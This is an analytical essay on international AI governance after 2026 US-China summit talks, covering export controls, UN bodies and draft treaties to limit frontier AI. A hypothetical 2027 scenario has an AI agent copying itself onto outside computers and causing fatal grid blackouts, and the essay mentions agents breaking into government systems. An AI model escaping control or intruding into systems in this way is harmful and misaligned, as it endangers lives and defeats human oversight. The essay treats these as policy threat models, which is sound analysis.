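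*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese text refers to AI. The similarity suggests that officials negotiated the wording rather than separately describing the same conversation afterwards.

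The wording commits the US and China to little. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

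The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that by late October the two governments were discussing whether cooperation on AI could be one result of the Shenzhen meeting. On 11 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in New York that the warning channel was still being set up, according to the Russian state agency 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). He also hoped to exchange standards for testing large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

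After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's foreign ministry recorded Xi's call to keep AI under human control. But the ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

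Much of this has a precedent. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the September dialogue was the first only within the trade consultations. The incident channel is newer. The extension of human control from nuclear weapons to major military operations in general is also newer, if Bessent described it accurately. The agreement also matters because Trump had said that the main thing in AI was to beat China, and his government has now accepted in writing that the two countries share some of the risks.

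The United States has not accepted international rules. Trump told the other leaders at Shenzhen that his government would oppose regulation that might stifle AI. He opposed "globalist" regulation according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), but "robust" regulation according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on press pool reports. The first wording would leave room for a bargain between two governments, while the second would rule out strict rules of any kind. Under either wording, the American position on global rules is about the same as the one Kratsios gave in 2025.

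### Export controls, European delays and the UN

While the presidents prepared to meet, their governments were making AI technology harder to share. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. In October, China had proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. That may be right for a rule that requires little of either side, but a limit on training or computing power would require each government to give up something it is now trying to protect.

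The controls are also evidence that losing a veto player does not always make agreement easier. Jensen Huang, who had argued publicly for selling chips to China, resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia shortly before the summit. His departure, if it had any effect, weakened opposition to stricter controls. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) mentions that Trump's party also lost ground in the November midterm elections. A hostile Congress can obstruct a president but cannot negotiate with China in his place, and a treaty would still need the support of two thirds of the Senate.

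The European Union did reverse a stated position by postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. This is probably not a sign of loosened constraints, because the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, before the agent breaches, and it passed through the ordinary legislative process. The same amendment also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images.

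The UN's new AI bodies also follow an earlier timetable. Governments promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025. The panel's 40 members assess evidence and cannot make rules, and neither body deals with military uses. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 governments voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The vote does not show that the United States has lost influence, because no government has a veto in the General Assembly and the United States can still decline to act on the panel's findings.

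### A juncture, a near miss or gradual change

Whether a critical juncture has begun depends on the institution. For a binding agreement to limit dangerous AI, the case rests on two conditions that Zaidi and Dafoe drew from the 1940s: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in international politics. AI now meets the first. Models have proved famous mathematical conjectures and broken into government websites within the same year. The second is much more doubtful. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries were "never going to have a problem" while the two of them were in charge, and leaders who feel that way have little reason to give up an advantage.

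The case for loosened constraints is stronger for a narrower institution, the channel for Washington and Beijing to warn each other about AI accidents. Some analysts think it may prove the most consequential result of the September summit, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). They do not claim that a critical juncture has begun, but their view fits the theory reasonably well. The terms are unsettled, a handful of officials are writing them, and both presidents have said they want some arrangement. Decisions about what counts as an incident could affect the channel for years, much as a customs official's suggestion had lasting effects through the Treaty of Rome.

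The Washington summit is a weak candidate for a near miss, which requires a real possibility of change. Xi asked for safeguards, but Trump said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is", which was consistent with what his government had said for over a year. Mills's account, which stresses the absence of a binding agreement, comes closest to treating the summit as a near miss. An exchange of testing standards is a better candidate, since the American side raised it before Shenzhen and neither government has announced one. But Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, so it is too early to treat the idea as rejected.

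The third reading, gradual change, explains most of the record. *Global AI governance* (Huw Roberts and colleagues, 2024) argued that a powerful new central institution was unlikely and that governments would do better to strengthen their existing weak and overlapping bodies. Events since then largely fit this view. China and the United States placed their dialogue inside existing trade consultations, which is layering. The UN panel adds advice without replacing any authority, and Australia is adding duties to laws it had chosen to keep. American federal policy may be closer to drift. If regulation stays the same while AI agents become able to do a day's skilled work unaided, the rules will cover a smaller share of the risk.

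The forecast by Roberts and colleagues has held up through several shocks, which counts in its favour, though none of the shocks killed anyone or did large-scale damage. They wrote it before agents had broken into government systems, so one could object that it assumed calmer conditions. The evidence so far suggests gradual change in global rules, and possibly a small juncture in how two governments warn each other. Australian law is the best candidate for a juncture in domestic policy, if the files show that ministers would not have acted without the breach.

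Researchers can get better evidence before the archives open. Callen and colleagues asked Afghans what they expected to happen to their state. Researchers could likewise ask officials and company managers every few months what AI rules they expect in five years. If the answers varied widely after September 2026, that would support the claim of an opening more strongly than speeches do.

### Why the present so often gets the name

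Officials and writers often call the present a critical juncture for AI, and most of them use the term in its ordinary sense, to mean that the stakes are high and people should act soon. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries including the United States and China signed with the European Union in November 2023, called that autumn "a unique moment to act". Three years later, others still describe the present in similar terms. They may have been right each time about the stakes, but a critical juncture in the technical sense must be short compared with its legacy, and a period that never ends does not meet that condition.

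The phrase also helps people who draft treaties, lead safety institutes or ask legislatures for money, because their case is stronger if the chance to act is about to disappear. Companies can use the same argument to ask for looser rules, on the grounds that a rival country will otherwise pull ahead for good. People who use the phrase risk little, because if nothing changes, they can blame leaders for missing the chance.

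An observer today can establish at most half of the claim. Capoccia and Kelemen's definition allows someone to argue now that choices matter more than usual, but nobody can yet observe a legacy, because that requires seeing whether an arrangement outlasts the people and pressures that produced it. Under their scoring formula, the score cannot be positive until the legacy has lasted longer than the juncture did. If the opening began in September 2026 and closes in December, a resulting agreement would have to survive until about March 2027 before its score rose above zero.

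Participants have misjudged such moments before, expecting too much of the UN commission's vote for the Baruch Plan and too little of Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome. The incident channel could likewise matter less or more than expected. The first real evidence will come when an American model causes serious trouble in China, or a Chinese model does so in the United States. If either government uses the channel to report an embarrassing failure of its own before anyone else discovers it, it will have accepted a degree of openness that neither had accepted in 2025.

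## What an AI shock could lock in

A failure too large for either government to hide would test the incident channel and might also be an AI shock, a sudden AI-related event or jump in capability large enough to change what governments consider possible. A hypothetical case helps show which rules such a shock might produce, and how easily the process could stop before producing any.

### Three weeks in the spring of 2027

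Suppose that in March 2027 an American company's AI agent copies itself onto outside computers and gets into software that many electricity grids share. Over four days it cuts off power in parts of China, Germany and Japan, and several hundred people die, many of them in hospitals. The company stops most of the copies but can't say whether it has found them all. Within three weeks American and Chinese officials are negotiating.

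By then, the arguments against international limits that the danger is speculative and that companies can contain their own systems have lost much of their force. In Soifer's terms, this is the permissive condition. The talks could still collapse at once if officials in Beijing took the blackout for an American attack. Washington could explain itself through the incident channel, but Beijing would have to believe the explanation. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that in September the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. A week before that agreement, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the problem. If one country's model kills people in the other, that view may harden, and the shock may lead to tighter chip controls instead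 of a treaty.

Officials who keep talking need a text to discuss. The only binding AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the treaty creates no duties specifically for general-purpose models, the kind in this scenario. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes the other main international texts as soft law. Under the G7's code for advanced AI, for example, companies report on their own conduct. Negotiators who wanted to limit dangerous models would have to turn to drafts by private researchers.

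*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft treaty. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects a catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty's fifteen articles would ban the largest training runs, put AI chips under inspection and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty with a very different aim, under which the United States and its allies would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Both drafts rest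 on Friedman's reasoning, since they are meant to be ready if leaders suddenly decide to act.

However, the drafts may not fit the emergency. In the scenario, the model that did the damage was already in use, while Scher and colleagues would mainly restrict the training of new models and let people keep using existing ones. They accept that once a model can do catastrophic harm, governments must also control how people run it, which would require more invasive measures than their draft contains. Their draft would therefore do more to prevent another disaster than to deal with the one that prompted leaders to negotiate. It also leaves much, including a precise definition of an AI chip, to annexes that nobody has written yet.

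Leaders then have to choose, and the two drafts differ on China's role. One makes China a joint governor of the agreement, while the other leaves it out of the founding group on the presumption that Washington would refuse anything else. An American president could also settle for a better hotline or a freeze of a few months.

Even a president who wanted the full MIRI agreement would face the dispute that divided Baruch and Gromyko over which steps should come first. Within 120 days, each country would have to declare the location, type and number of the chips in every sizeable cluster. Generals on both sides might regard that register as a list of targets. China would also be agreeing to stay behind, because its best models trail American ones by about seven months. Scher and colleagues describe a gentler route in six stages, which begins with a joint declaration and a promise not to be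 the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Frightened leaders could sign that within weeks, but their fear might pass before they reached the stages that required them to give something up.

Governments can adopt a text faster when there are fewer of them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) points out that 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while 125 took 91 months in the round that began in 1986. Agreement within weeks is plausible only among a few governments. A US president could bypass the Senate by promising only what the executive branch can do by itself, but an AI agreement joined this way may also be easy to leave. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations few so that the United States could join in this way, and the country has since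 left twice.

An agreement that gets this far still has to outlast the fear that produced it. As in Lieberson's calculation, the chances multiply. If the chance of success were 70 per cent, an invented figure, at each of the five points (talks, a usable draft, leaders' consent, adoption and survival), the overall chance would be only about 17 per cent. The real figure could be higher, because leaders who badly want an agreement will work around a poor draft. Still, even if a shock made an agreement far more likely than it is today, the effort could remain more likely to fail than to succeed.

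### One central body or many

Six years earlier, Cihon and colleagues had set out the main trade-off in designing such an agreement. They asked whether one global institution should handle a set of AI issues or many overlapping bodies should share them.

A central institution can be powerful. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with World Trade Organization rules. Separate bodies can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, although these are potent greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to correct this until 2016. Having many bodies is also expensive for poorer countries, which can't send experts to every meeting.

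A central institution takes longer to create and may adapt badly to circumstances its founders did not expect. Companies that want to influence it can focus on a single body. Its founders have to choose between strict rules, which may keep powerful states out, and weak rules that everyone can accept. Cihon and colleagues conclude that locking in a badly designed body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because an ineffective institution that survives can block better ones.

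They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being, and it has. An AI shock could create the political will that a central body needs, but it would also leave very little time to design one, and on their account the design largely determines whether centralization helps or harms. The MIRI draft partly addresses this problem. One body sets the limits, but the United States and China each run their own verification and receive everything the central inspectors learn, so both governments would still have their own information if the inspectors failed.

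### Seats, votes and companies

The two drafts differ on nearly every part of the founding design. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also recommends how a limit on AI training should end.

| | Scher and colleagues | Forethought | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Any state may join, but the United States and China govern | Nine founders, with others free to buy in | Assumes NATO members and China |
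| **Votes** | Both governments must agree | By equity, with 52 per cent for the United States | The parties must agree on when to relax the limit |
| **Companies** | May own chips, but must keep large clusters in monitored sites | Build the AI under contract and may hold equity without votes | No formal role |
| **Limit on training** | None above 10²⁴ operations | None above 10²⁷ without the project's approval | A cap, at a level left open |
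| **Amendment** | Both governments | Two thirds of votes | Not covered |
| **Duration** | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Interim, until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner | Five years, with a possible two more |
| **Notice to leave** | 12 months | Not covered | 4 months |

The voting rules would probably last longest. In the MIRI draft, an amendment takes effect as soon as the United States and China agree on it. Other members may suggest changes but have no vote, so they would have less say than small states received in the UN Charter. The governing council can admit new members only if both of its original members consent. India or the European Union could therefore spend decades asking for a seat, as Brazil and Germany have at the Security Council.

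Forethought's rules seem to restrain the United States more. It holds 52 per cent of the equity, so it can decide ordinary questions alone, but major ones, such as when to release a model, need two thirds of the votes. The other eight founders hold 15 per cent between them, countries in good standing share 10 per cent, and the remaining 23 per cent is for sale. Companies may buy some of it, but their equity carries no votes. If companies bought all of it, and only voting equity counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. That is just over two thirds, so it could decide major questions alone too.

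The proposal guards against this by requiring two thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions. But the draft treaty in the appendix, which a hurried negotiator would be most likely to copy, omits that condition. Forethought presents the document as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, so the omission may be an oversight. If governments adopted the text as it stands, the United States could block any attempt to add the condition later.

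Companies raise a difficulty that did not arise with atomic energy, because they own most of the chips and models that an AI agreement would cover and employ most of the people who understand them. Under Forethought's plan, members choose which company builds the AI and could in principle replace that company. But after several years, only its staff would know the project's systems well, so switching to another company would cause a long delay. Learning effects like those Pierson describes could make the first contract last nearly as long as the treaty.

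The choice of what to inspect may also be hard to change later. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They concentrate instead on chips because these are expensive, specialized and easy to count. Inspectors would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Once an agency has hired chip inspectors and governments have moved their chips into a few monitored buildings, it will be easier to keep counting chips than to switch, even if something else becomes a better sign of danger.

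### Rules that go out of date

Critics of early rules can object that a limit based on chips would not last long enough to lock anyone in. They can cite the MIRI draft itself, which uses an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, the amount at which the ban begins. After two years of progress at that rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in under three months. To keep the same level of protection, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to fewer than two, and eventually they would have to inspect home computers.

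Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed about sevenfold, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress would.

Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under a cap on computation alone. Scher and colleagues address this problem by proposing to restrict research as well. Large training runs could use only approved techniques, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for intelligence agencies to follow. But a handful of people with a new idea and ordinary computers are much harder to find than a data centre, so governments would find this part of the agreement the hardest to verify.

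The objection is right about numbers such as 10²⁴ but much weaker for seats and votes. The Security Council's veto has lasted longer than the empires and most of the weapons of 1945. An agreement could easily keep its voting rules after its technical limits stopped working. That might be worse than having no agreement, because governments could point to the existing body whenever someone proposed a better one.

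### When AI enforces the rules

Institutions usually change eventually because leaders die, officials reinterpret the rules or rivals grow strong enough to overturn them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could remove most of these causes of change. The founders of an institution could train an AI system to interpret their aims and store copies of it in many places, using error correction to keep them identical. A fresh copy of this original interpreter could be started up to answer each new question. Other AI systems would carry out its rulings, and regular comparison with the original would reveal any change in their behaviour. If the institution also had military and economic power that nobody could challenge, the paper argues, it could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

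They argue that this would be technically feasible, not that it is likely. It requires AI that reliably does what its designers intend, which present methods cannot guarantee. A country outside the arrangement could also defeat it, so one treaty among rivals would not be enough.

A permanent interpreter that always gave the rule-makers' answer would prevent what the theory of gradual change calls conversion, such as judges' unexpected use of Article 177. It would not prevent drift, because a rule that machines apply exactly can still cover less and less of the problem. AI enforcement could therefore keep an obsolete rule in force as written while removing the usual way of repairing it.

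A simpler form of automatic enforcement already appears in the drafts. Scher and colleagues mention chips that would stop working unless several governments kept renewing their approval. Forethought's plan would let every founder shut down the project's data centres. Such mechanisms would deter cheating and also turn a legal veto into a physical one. Security Council members were able to soften their veto by reinterpreting abstentions, but reinterpreting a treaty would not restart a chip that lacked one government's approval.

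### The price of keeping rules open

Founders can keep an agreement open to change by adding a review clause, setting an expiry date, or granting its powers in stages. The case for committing firmly and early is that delay makes control harder, because chips spread to more places, governments may build secret data centres, and companies have more to lose. A firm commitment also gives other countries a reason to accept the burden of inspections. The drawback is that negotiators choose the rules when they know least about the technology and are most frightened.

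A review clause is the easiest safeguard to adopt and probably the weakest. The MIRI draft calls for a conference every three years, but only the two governing states could act on its recommendations. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years and have never amended it. Members of the IMF also review their quotas regularly without agreeing to shift much power. Reviews give critics a regular opportunity to argue for changes in front of the other members, but those who benefit from the existing rules can still refuse to change them.

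An expiry date changes what happens when the parties cannot agree. Under the MIRI draft, the limits continue if the United States and China disagree, so either can stop them from being relaxed. Under Finke's proposal, a new organization would spend five years working out when AI development could safely resume. If the parties then rejected its conditions and could not agree on a two-year extension, the limits would lapse. Any party whose consent was necessary could therefore end the limits by withholding it. An expiry clause keeps bad rules from persisting because the parties cannot agree to repeal them, but it risks letting a single government end good ones.

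Finke acknowledges that expiry dates have further drawbacks. Companies that expected a limit to lapse could spend its last year preparing to train much larger models, and everyone with a stake in the outcome would concentrate their lobbying on the same date. The record of expiry dates is mixed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members made it permanent. The United States and Russia extended New START, which limited their nuclear weapons, once, for five years, but Russia later suspended its participation and the treaty expired. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had working inspections and nearly universal membership by the end of its initial term, while New START depended on two rivals whose relations had broken down. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would be more like New START.

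Rules on leaving an agreement involve the same choice. Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest-built large data centre took about that long, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues require a year, during which a departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, others could use force against it. These terms might keep a small country from leaving, but it is hard to see who would impose them on the United States or China.

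Governments can introduce powers in stages, starting with something small. In the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, they promised mainly to cooperate and do research, and they agreed on binding cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that order and would impose limits first, then set the conditions for relaxing them later. The MIRI draft gives its director-general a limited emergency power to change thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governing states approve it. This would let the agency react to a discovery like the transformer without giving one official lasting control, but either state could undo an urgent change by withholding its approval.

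Interim arrangements can work, although some last despite being called temporary, as Germany's Basic Law did. Forethought's model is Intelsat, a satellite organization that a small group of governments founded in 1964 under temporary agreements that gave the United States a majority of the votes. Permanent agreements replaced them in 1973 and ended that majority. Intelsat's other members had grown and wanted a larger share, and the United States still needed them as partners. A country that controlled AGI might not need partners at all, so it is risky to wait until as much as five years after AGI to settle permanent terms, as Forethought proposes. The other members would have more leverage if the deadline fell before anyone built AGI.

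Some rules also need to last longer than others. Technical thresholds may need to change within weeks, while inspectors need years of secure funding and access to be useful. An expiry date for the founders' special voting rights seems worth its drawbacks, especially if it left the limits and inspections in force. Neither draft includes such a clause, and the governments that would lose power under it are the ones whose signatures matter most. They might accept it in the first weeks after a disaster, when each needs the other's consent and neither can be sure which will be stronger when the clause takes effect.
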